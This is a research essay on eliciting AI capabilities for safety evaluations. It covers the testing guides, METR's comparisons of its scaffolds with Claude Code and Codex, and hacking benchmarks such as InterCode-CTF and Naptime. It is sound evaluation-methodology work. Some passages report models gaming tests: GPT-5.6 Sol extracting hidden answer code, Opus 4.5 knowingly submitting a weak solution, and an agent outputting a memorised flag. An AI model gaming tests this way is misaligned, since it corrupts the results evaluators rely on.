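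The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs as an optional setting. They tested 14 models and ran each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could make it fail. Their concern is reliability in everyday use, but the finding also matters for sorting failures, because a single failed run is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Some failures that look real may also become successes if the request is reworded slightly.

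### Splitting the test items

The fourth guide is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore. The Network wrote it for outside testers, especially new ones. It builds on NIST's draft and includes more about elicitation.

Its most specific advice, which draws on AISI's protocol, is to divide the test items into three sets. Testers experiment freely on an exploratory set, typically two to five items, to see how the model behaves. They compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, usually 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over. The Network calls failure to keep the sets apart one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

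Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a tester uses 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for evaluation. The tester tries twenty prompts, each with a true success rate of 50% on such items. A score on $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true success rate, so each prompt's score on the tuning set is typically off by about 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 58%. A tester who reported that figure would claim an eight-point improvement that didn't exist.

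The winning prompt has no such advantage on the 46 unseen items, but with so few items, a true rate of 50% can produce scores from about 36% to 64%. Repeating each item helps only partly, because it averages out randomness in the model's answers but not in which items ended up in the set. The Network acknowledges that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, and that someone with a very large benchmark needn't use 70% of it for tuning. That doesn't help a tester with thirty expensive tasks, who has no good way to split them.

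The Network also addresses the conflict between comparability and elicitation. Testers should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but should use the same prompts only if that suits the question they are asking. If they want to know what each model can do, a prompt that works badly on one model gives them little evidence about that model's abilities.

### Settings, logs and shared software

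Much of the Network's document covers record-keeping. For every change to a prompt or setting, testers record what they changed, why, and how the score changed. They also record the settings they tried and discarded, and keep the full transcripts, the model version, the code version and the name of the company that served the model. The company matters because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in, or one may round the model's parameters to save memory, which may make it less capable.

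The Network suggests catching a degraded model by checking that results on the exploratory set are broadly in line with the developer's published scores. With five items, this check can detect only a gross fault, because a healthy model that normally gets 80% of items right will get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. An unreleased model may also have no published scores to compare against.

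Some of what a tester needs is easier to share as code than as advice. AISI gives away Inspect, a toolkit for running tests on models, and in June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook on the surrounding systems, such as safe places to run a model's code and ways to manage calls to the companies that serve the models. AISI says every team attempting serious evaluation used to build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documented it. The testing group Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its platform for running evaluations on top of Inspect. Outsiders have clearly acquired useful engineering this way without working at a developer, though they did not get a sense of which prompt to try.

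Reporting standards help readers more than testers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires at minimum a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation, including any tools or scaffold and the resource limits. This lets outsiders judge whether the elicitation met good practice and resembled what a real attacker could do, but a tester who meets the standard in full may still have elicited badly.

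### Agents and safeguards

The Network's document leaves out tests of agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol, among other sources. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, in which people try to get around a model's safety restrictions. Question-and-answer tests are a reasonable place for a new testing organization to start, but most of the failures on METR's lists occur in agents, such as ignoring half the tools, waiting for a human, running out of budget, or losing track of the goal. A newcomer who follows the Network's advice exactly will learn how to keep clean data and good records but will get very little practice in deciding whether an agent's failure is spurious.

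The gap may narrow, since AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will agree on further guidance, particularly on agents.

The guides omit safeguard tests, but safeguards can still affect capability results because a refusal lowers the score. The Network tells testers to record whether safeguards were on and to look for refusals in the transcripts, but it admits that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended ones. METR treats ethical refusals as spurious, on the grounds that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. A developer can follow this advice easily by training a version of the model that rarely refuses. An outside tester without the access to do this can count a refused run as a success, which assumes the model has the ability being tested, or as a failure, which may hide that ability.

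### Which fix to try next

An outside tester can simply follow the guides on how to split the items, what to log, which settings to report, and which known types of failure to look for. The guides give much less help in choosing a fix.

METR tells testers to start with the most important causes of failure, which identifies the problem to work on but not the solution. Suppose an agent on a long task keeps reaching the limit on how much text it can take in at once. The tester could make it summarise its progress, remove old material or hand parts of the job to a second copy of the model. METR's list of trade-offs has a warning about each. Short summaries can omit something important, and long ones can use up the space they were supposed to save. Removing old material can confuse the model, and handing work over can obscure a crucial detail. These warnings help, but the right amount of summary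 depends on the model, the task and the budget, and testers have to find it by trial and error, as the Glasgow physicists did with the grease.

The Network's rule that testers write down why they made each change might help beginners in the long run. The rule includes no guidance on how to choose changes, but a few hundred such records from experienced testers would show a beginner how they choose. Testers would have to publish the records, which would become less useful as models changed.

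### When to stop

Under METR's stopping rule, the tester has to judge what counts as one of the "five causes of failure". Refusing, stopping early and asking for help could be three causes or a single one called "behaving like a chat assistant". A tester who divides causes more finely will reach five sooner and will have fixed less.

The Frontier Model Forum ties the amount of effort to the threat instead. It says assessors should aim for what relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their money, skills and alternatives. If a model is only slightly better than the last one, assessors may be able to estimate the gains from elicitation using earlier assessments, while a big jump in ability calls for more experiments. This is a better principle because it ties the work to its purpose, but it requires the tester to estimate how good an attacker's elicitation would be, which is also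 hard. A tester who underestimates what elicitation can do will also underestimate the attacker.

Budgets often determine how much elicitation testers do. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what evaluators should prioritise, including in elicitation, as a question on which the Network had no agreed answer. The July document still called it an open question which steps a tester with few resources should put first. France's national AI evaluation institute has since suggested starting from the decision that the test will inform, and doing light testing before anything deeper. That would sometimes justify stopping early, because further elicitation won't change the decision if a model has already crossed a danger threshold after an afternoon's work. If the model has scored well below the threshold, the tester still has to judge whether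 more effort would have raised the score.

### Whether a failure is real

A tester who calls a failure real is predicting that work nobody has done wouldn't easily fix it. A fix that works across many tasks shows that the failure was spurious, but after ten fixes have failed, an eleventh might still work. Experienced testers have seen many similar failures and remember which ones went away, and that memory is most of what the guides can't supply.

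Models can do part of the sorting. METR used a model's ability to recognise a failure as one sign that the failure was spurious, and the Network now recommends software that scans transcripts for particular problems, provided that people check a sample of its results. A scanner would apply the same definitions to every run, which two human testers won't, but people have to agree on those definitions first. In the invented example, a scanner trained on the first tester's labels would reproduce 55 or 75, and one trained on the second's would reproduce 49 or 61.

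### Nobody seems to have tested the guides

No published study appears to have tested whether people who follow one of these guides elicit more from a model than people who don't. The closest work, *Frontier Lag*, covers what researchers in five applied fields disclose about their elicitation, so it can't show whether a guide would have raised their scores.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. An institute could recruit a couple of dozen competent engineers with no background in elicitation and give them all the same model, tasks and budget. Half would get METR's guidelines and AISI's checklist, and a few of the institute's own testers would do the same tasks for comparison. If the engineers with the guides came close to the experienced testers, that would count heavily against the idea that elicitation is a skill learned only on the job. If the guides made no difference, the skill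 could be hard to write down, or these guides could just be too general. To help tell which, a third group of engineers should get the experienced testers' complete logs from a similar model. Two people should also classify every failure independently, since otherwise a difference between the groups might come from how the failures were classified.

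## METR's comparisons of its own tuning with that of OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has twice compared its elicitation with a developer's work on the same model. In 2024, it found that OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 far more than METR's additions did. In February 2026, it found that its scaffolds did about as well as Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic build for their customers.

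### What OpenAI and METR each added to GPT-4

METR advises developers to add a safety margin to their test results, because later elicitation may bring out more capability than the test did. To estimate roughly how large the margin should be, METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and then how much more METR's own staff could improve it.

METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families. An agent might have to repair a misconfigured server, build a small web service, or estimate a quantity without internet access. Question-answering and reasoning tasks carried about 60% of the weight. Only two tasks involved hacking, and both were very easy.

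The first agent was GPT-4 before any post-training, in a minimal scaffold that let it run commands. METR then put two later versions, both post-trained by OpenAI, in the same scaffold. After that it kept the newer version and improved the scaffold in stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images. Finally it added a reward model, a version of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings to score the agent's possible actions. At each step GPT-4 proposed eight actions, and the agent took the one with the highest score.

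The raw model succeeded on 5% (±2 percentage points) of the tasks. With OpenAI's post-training and the same minimal scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 30% (±6). METR's additions together raised this to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the last two figures are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, so METR's additions may have had no effect, or more than half the effect of OpenAI's post-training. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent made about as much difference as OpenAI's post-training.

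METR also tried two off-the-shelf agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, a simple scheme in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent running on the same model. The ReAct agent did very poorly until METR added its own code for cutting off long outputs and stopping hung commands. Some outsiders are evidently much better at elicitation than others. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

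### Skill or access

METR gained 8 points after what it called "nontrivial effort", while OpenAI had gained 25. The difference could mean that OpenAI's staff knew how to make GPT-4 act as an agent and METR's staff didn't.

But OpenAI also had the model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data, and could train the model further in any way it liked. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, which let it give the model examples to imitate but not rewards to learn from. The interface also probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR thought full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

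The experiment can't separate skill from access, because METR and OpenAI worked on different tasks. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and overstates OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI also went first, so METR had to improve a model in which many of the easiest failures had already been fixed. A fair comparison would give both teams the same raw model, the same means of training it and the same few months to work.

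METR listed other caveats. It had included some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at least once, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents of about that level. On the other hand, it had left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. The tasks also weren't chosen to represent dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities may be further from what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do, in which case more easy gains would remain.

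The cause of OpenAI's lead has limited importance for outside testing, because testers normally receive the model after post-training. The model METR received already included the benefit of whatever OpenAI's staff knew, and METR's simplest agent went from 5% to 30% without any extra work by METR. Testers lose that benefit if the developer gives them an unfinished version. Post-training also helps much less with abilities that the developer never trained for, or trained the model to refuse to use.

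### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

In 2024 METR wrote that it expected developers to have "significantly better agents", meaning agents with better browsing, better use of images, more computation spent on choosing each action, and better ways to handle long tasks. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had put much work into Claude Code and Codex, and some readers doubted METR's results because METR mostly used its own scaffolds. In February of that year METR therefore compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in METR's scaffolds.

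METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 was a version of ReAct, in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Codex is a similar loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but it can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps.

METR compared Codex with Triframe, a more complicated agent. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice on strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the action with the highest rating. METR's 2024 agent worked similarly, but it used a separate model, trained on thousands of human ratings, to rate the proposals.

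Both companies' products have prompts that are much more elaborate than those in METR's scaffolds and that include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company had also optimized its product for its own models, whereas METR hadn't optimized either of its scaffolds for a particular model family.

METR scored each combination by its time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced for METR. They estimate an agent's chance of completing a task as

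$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes skilled people, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the chance is 50%, and $h$ is the time horizon. If $\beta=1$, an agent with a two-hour horizon has one chance in three on a four-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

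### What 50.7% and 14.5% mean

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. These percentages are shares of resampled datasets, not of tasks won. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the test. In the time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues randomly draw task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, allowing repeats at each step. They recalculate the time horizon from the redrawn data and repeat the procedure 10,000 times.

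Claude Code led ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is close to an even split. Triframe led Codex in about 85.5%. That leans towards Triframe, but by the usual standard a difference is significant only if one scaffold leads in about 97.5% of samples.

METR found that the work OpenAI and Anthropic had put into their products had not given either one an advantage large enough to detect on METR's tasks. This doesn't prove that the scaffolds being compared are equally good, because a test too noisy to detect a real difference could also produce a bootstrap result near 50%.

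### Looking for an excuse for the products

METR made several checks that could only have helped the companies' products. It looked for tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, read the transcripts from those tasks, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. It also added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left.

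The products might still have needed more tokens than METR's scaffolds. METR initially gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, in every scaffold. It plotted how each combination of model and scaffold would have scored at lower budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. Claude Code's curve hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR measured it again with 32 million. The horizon barely changed in this preliminary measurement, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why Claude Code didn't outperform METR's scaffolds.

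The transcripts suggest a better explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs with a short report to a user who didn't exist, offering, for example, to save its changes in the project's version history. This habit came from post-training, and OpenAI's own scaffold did not remove it. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR guessed that the model liked ticking items off a list and disliked unticking them. On another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 repeatedly used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results.

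People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents work alone. The polite closing report that helps a programmer is useless in METR's test. A programmer might well have told Opus 4.5 to go back to step one, but in METR's test nobody was there to do so. The companies' engineers had learned plenty about scaffolds, but much of it applied to interactive use.

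### What a private agent might still do

METR ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI version that might have used the scaffold better. METR doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon. But METR (2026) estimates that horizons have been doubling about every 196 days, so an advantage somewhat short of a doubling could still equal several months of AI progress. An earlier trial makes a large advantage less likely. METR had tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model of the same kind, and had seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds. It had also seen no major improvement with Claude Code on two older Anthropic models.

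METR also described the code connecting the products to its tests as "still rough around the edges". It thought that small changes, such as a prompt encouraging the agent not to give up early, could have helped the products moderately. Anthropic's staff might have made such changes right away. METR's scaffolds also had a small advantage, because each product was compared with the scaffold that seemed to suit its model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

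A more serious limitation is that the companies' own capability testers don't have to use the products that customers use. METR's 2024 expectation was about the agents developers would have, and the February comparison doesn't rule out that a developer has a better agent than any it has released.

Other researchers have since obtained similar results with public scaffolds. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) detected no average advantage for Anthropic's or OpenAI's scaffold over a neutral one. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports a Shandong University study in which the most elaborate and the most minimal of three scaffolds had success rates equivalent to within five percentage points.

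### Two or three weeks of an engineer's time

METR did not put enormous effort into its scaffolds. For the time-horizon paper, it spent the most time on elicitation for OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about two to three engineer-weeks each. The other models used the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. Of the scaffolds in the February comparison, ReAct is very similar to the one Kwa and colleagues used for most models, and Triframe is the one they used for o1, which had seemed to struggle with tools and with acting as an agent.

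The figure of two or three weeks doesn't include the time METR's engineers had already spent learning to build agents. They had been doing so since at least 2023, and a newcomer would need longer. But they gained that experience at METR, though some may also have learned relevant skills in earlier jobs.

Kwa and colleagues call their elicitation effort limited and treat their results as a reasonable lower bound. In their sample of failed runs, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of 32 failures, compared with 8 of 31 for an older version of GPT-4. This category includes submitting an answer without checking it. METR's own guidelines class an unchecked answer as a spurious failure if the agent has plenty of budget left, and most models' scores levelled off well below the token limit. So even after weeks of tuning, some of o1's failures may have been of a kind that METR considers easy to fix.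 Another possible reason for o1's higher count, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that it succeeded at more tasks, so its remaining failures were on harder ones.

How much this matters depends on what the measurement is used for. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if the true horizons are half as long as measured, AI will be able to do month-long tasks only about 0.6 years later. If poor elicitation has instead made the measured horizons half as long as the true ones, the date would be earlier by about as much. A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size, but a factor of two could change the answer for someone checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

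### Borrowing the developer's scaffold

METR no longer has to build a better scaffold than the developers do, because it can use a company's own product if that works better for a given model. In 2026 METR described choosing among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others on a small development set, and fixing spurious failures there before the main test. The main test consists of about a thousand runs, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Most of the reasons METR lists for delay are practical, such as broken infrastructure, tasks that need repair, and runs that people have to review for cheating.

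Developers have begun to help outside testers with setup. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors", according to METR (2026). At least some of what OpenAI's staff know about running Codex could therefore be written down, and OpenAI was willing to share it under a confidentiality agreement.

METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating. In the ReAct scaffold, METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester who compares two scaffolds only by score may pick the one that encourages cheating. For the February comparison,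 METR used a model to scan all the runs for cheating, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

### Which of the four skills METR tested

These comparisons test skill at building scaffolds best, and by 2026 METR showed no measurable disadvantage in it against the companies' public products. METR's work on time horizons concentrates on this skill, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) defines elicitation as modifying the scaffolding around an agent to give it the best chance of succeeding.

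METR only partly tested the effect of prompting. The products' elaborate prompts gave them no visible advantage, but METR changed the prompt and the rest of the scaffold together, so a good prompt could have made up for a weakness elsewhere. To test the prompts separately, a tester would have to put Anthropic's prompt into ReAct and METR's into Claude Code, with everything else unchanged.

The February comparison involved no fine-tuning, since METR used both models as their developers had trained them. The 2024 experiment included a little fine-tuning through OpenAI's restricted interface. Developers could still be far better than METR at fine-tuning.

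METR recognised a post-training artefact without OpenAI's help when it noticed GPT-5 addressing an absent user. But that was an easy case, and METR had already listed similar habits in its 2024 guidelines. To find out whether inside experience helps with harder cases, METR would have to give the same transcripts to people from OpenAI's post-training team and see whether they would have fixed any of the failures that METR had accepted as real.

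## Two hacking benchmarks on which the first testers scored models too low

METR's scaffolds did about as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. On two hacking benchmarks in 2024, later testers published scores three to twenty times as high as the first ones, which had come from staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. The scores are hard to compare directly because the models and some of the tasks also changed.

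### From 29% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises that *InterCode* (2023) took from picoCTF, a hacking practice site for high-school students. In an early test, GPT-4 solved 40 of them.

In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks. In the hacking tests described in Google's first *Gemini* report (2023), the model could type commands in a Bash shell. Phuong and colleagues noticed that the agent often had the right action among its candidates but didn't rank it first, which suggests that more attempts would have raised the score.

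That September, Talor Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of the 100 tasks with a scaffold called EnIGMA. Its main new feature was a set of interactive tools, such as a debugger, that stay open from one command to the next.

Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) without any interactive tools. The team, from the independent group Palisade Research, started with InterCode's original scaffold, which allowed ten actions, showed the agent only its last five, and cut off each output at 500 characters. After reading the logs, they gave the agent its full history, raised the cut-off to 3,500 characters, and allowed two more actions because agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They switched to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and installed other programs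 that the model had tried to use. They also turned on an OpenAI feature that keeps the model's output in a fixed format, which helped it write valid commands. Under METR's guidelines, many of the failures they fixed would count as spurious.

They then tried different prompting schemes. With ReAct, which METR also used, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks. The final agent had 30 actions and five attempts at each task, and o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote it a plan before the twelfth action. A more elaborate scheme that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better.

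The percentages have different denominators. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because these needed internet resources that were unavailable. If those count as failures, Palisade's agent solved 81 tasks and EnIGMA solved 72. If all of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85 tasks, it solved 85% of them and Palisade's agent solved 95%. Either way, Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 points to about ten. Palisade's agent also had five attempts per task, while *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA's test as having no repeated attempts. The step from 72% to 95% is therefore weak evidence of better elicitation, but the rise from 29% is too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

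### Newer models or better elicitation

Turtayev and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, so they can't say what their agent would have scored with Gemini 1.0, but they did measure how much one model's score could change. These are their results for GPT-4o on the 85 tasks.

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| Original scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| Improved scaffold with ReAct, no plan | 5 | 78 |
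| The same, with a plan by GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| The same, with a plan by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

Elicitation alone tripled the number of tasks GPT-4o solved, from 26 to 79. Extra attempts with the old scaffold account for at most 17 of the 53 additional tasks. The stronger planner then added only two more. With a single attempt in the original scaffold, GPT-4o had solved fewer tasks than both the older GPT-4 (40) and the newer o1-preview (49).

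The team also tested the final agent with one component changed at a time. The agent solved eight fewer tasks when it went back to InterCode's way of reading commands, four fewer when it was limited to ten actions, and three fewer without the extra software. These drops are small compared with the total gain, presumably because the other components made up for whichever one was missing. Every version in this comparison kept ReAct and the five attempts, so it can't show how much either contributed.

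Google's later results make the model look more important. *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on Google's open-weight models, reports that Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of 76 tasks (37%) and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 (82%). It refers readers to the March paper for the method, so the scaffold was probably similar. But luck or something in the procedure must also have changed, because Gemini 1.0's count rose from 24 to 28 even though the number of tasks fell.

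*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the model and kept the same scaffold, an improved version of EnIGMA. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 solved 42%, 60% and 66% of 91 InterCode-CTF tasks. Fine-tuning on simulated solutions to other exercises raised these scores to 65%, 74% and 82%.

There is no good way to divide the 66-point rise from 29% to 95% between better elicitation and newer models. Elicitation was enough to raise GPT-4o's score by nearly that much, but a newer model seems to have produced most of a similar rise with Gemini. Separating the two effects would require running Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's scaffold, and none of these papers reports such a run.

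### Meta's prompt and Project Zero's debugger

The second benchmark allows a better comparison, because the later testers ran some of the same models. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) reported Meta's tests of whether models could exploit bugs in small programs. Meta generated most of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised them. The model received the whole program and had to reply with one input that would trigger the bug. It couldn't run anything or write out its reasoning. Meta concluded that models "have a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state.

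Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024) reported very different results. They work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, and thought the way Meta posed the tasks made them unrealistically difficult. Their scaffold, Naptime, let a model form a hypothesis, test it, and revise it, as human security researchers do. It had a code browser, a Python tool for building inputs, a debugger for running the program and inspecting its memory, and a way to report success, which triggered an automatic check. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

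One published example shows why this helped. In it, a program reads a number, then the length of a string, then the string, which it copies into a space with room for 32 characters. Given Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with a row of letters. The program would take four of those letters as the length, find that the string was too short, and stop without crashing. With Naptime, GPT-4 at first made the same mistake. But it then ran the program, saw the error message and worked out what had gone wrong. It added the missing number, and the next input crashed the program.

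The post reports top scores of 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests, up from 0.05 in Meta's paper, and 0.76 on the advanced memory tests, up from 0.24. (In a buffer overflow, input too long for its space overwrites neighbouring memory.) Project Zero also reran Meta's prompt, so its GPT-4 Turbo results show how scores changed with the model held fixed.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
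|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory, better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, with an easy way out removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The buffer-overflow result is about as clear as elicitation results get. One attempt with Naptime beat twenty with Meta's prompt by a wide margin.

On the advanced test, Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's score, but by less than the headline tripling. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, not 0.24. Project Zero doubled that to 0.32 by detecting crashes more reliably, without changing the model or the prompt. Some programs also had an unintended bug that was much easier to trigger. With that bug removed, Naptime raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32 with one attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 with twenty.

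Weaker models gained less from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on the buffer-overflow tests, and Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain ability level to chain several tools together. They also found that Meta had left out of its prompt that the model had to exploit a vulnerability, an omission they had at first copied. Adding one sentence to say so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts, a larger gain than the tools had given that model.

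### Working at a developer wasn't enough

Palisade didn't rerun Google DeepMind's Gemini, and Project Zero didn't rerun Meta's Llama. Meta almost certainly underestimated Llama too, since any model is at a disadvantage when it can't run the program or write down its reasoning. The evidence that Google DeepMind underestimated Gemini is more circumstantial, because the company's score rose so much with a newer model. Still, Meta's staff missed large and fairly obvious gains on GPT-4 Turbo, so working at an AI developer evidently doesn't guarantee good elicitation.

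Project Zero isn't a clear example of an outsider, because it belongs to Google, and Glazunov and Brand mention working with colleagues at Google DeepMind. But the knowledge they describe using came mainly from years of looking for bugs by hand, and they modelled the tools on what a human researcher uses. Knowing that everyone who does this job uses a debugger was more useful here than knowing how OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4.

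Habits from the hacking field mattered less on InterCode-CTF. The extra hacking software accounted for three solved tasks in Palisade's ablation, fewer than the output format did. EnIGMA's specialised tools were unnecessary. Palisade relied mostly on general methods from published papers, and rediscovered other know-how over several weeks of reading logs and fixing what went wrong. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone from an AI developer taught it any of this.

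Testers don't always adopt a published fix right away. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) notes that when Meta tested whether its largest Llama 3.1 model could carry out cyberattacks by itself, the test software still lacked an agent structure and interactive commands. Meta released the model in July 2024, a month after the Naptime post, so the post may have come too late for Meta to change the test.

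### A kind test of skill

Elicitation is easier to practise on an easy benchmark with known answers. Palisade knew that high-school students could solve the tasks, so it had reason to keep trying after every failure, and it could use the checking software to see immediately whether a flag was right. Testers may have neither advantage when they test whether an unreleased model can do something no model has done before. Glazunov and Brand make a similar point about their own exercises, in which there is always a bug and the input always arrives the same way, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look.

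Wei and colleagues show how little experience such a test requires. They divided 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing, and had an open-weight model improve its own prompts and scaffold, or train on its own successes, with no outside help. For less than $36 of computing, the best method raised the success rate on the test tasks by more than 40% over a baseline of 58%. That method rewrote the prompt after each failure on a task, so it required feedback on whether each attempt had failed. But training on only 33 successful runs from the development tasks also improved results on the test tasks. Palisade tuned and scored its agent on the same 85 tasks, so its 95% success rate probably somewhat overstates how well the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind.

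Models may also do well on public exercises because they remember the solutions. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks looked simple enough to answer almost at once. They suspect that some of the benchmark was in the training data but believe most of the improvement is genuine. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of the exercises in a reused university-level benchmark but 6.3% in live competitions. When they added web search to one agent, its score on the old benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, partly because it looked up published solutions. A tester who saw only the scores would have attributed the rise to good elicitation.

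In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents using models from 2026 had carried out an attack before finding each flag. On InterCode-CTF, the agents had done so for a median of 64% of the flags. They found some of the rest legitimately, since an agent can work out an answer in its reasoning. But in one run, the agent couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, called the exercise "well-known" and produced the flag anyway.

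This objection limits what Palisade's success shows about harder tests, but it doesn't excuse the first testers. Google DeepMind had the same known answers and instant feedback, and memorization could have helped little on Meta's generated programs. The first testers most likely got scores that were far too low on such easy tests because they hadn't put much work into elicitation.

### The same kind of test in 2026

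The 2024 scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do. By 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 74 of the 76 challenges in Google's easy hacking suite, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Cybench, a benchmark taken from professional-level competitions, stayed useful only a little longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, without needing repeated attempts. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the UK's AISI found in February 2026 that the best models could solve nearly all its medium-to-hard exercises.

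Low scores still occur. Milner and colleagues ran six strong 2026 models in a public scaffold with its default settings and a limit of $3 per attempt. The median model found the flag in 79% of its InterCode-CTF runs, well below Palisade's 2024 result with GPT-4o, and in only 36% of its Cybench runs. The study was meant to examine how agents find flags, not to maximize scores, and its tasks and models differ from Palisade's and Anthropic's. But in at least two of its logs, one from each benchmark, the agent couldn't reach the computer it needed because the network address didn't work. Treating 36% as the limit of these models' ability would repeat the mistake of 2024, this time outside the developers.

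## Open competitions and hobbyist fine-tuners

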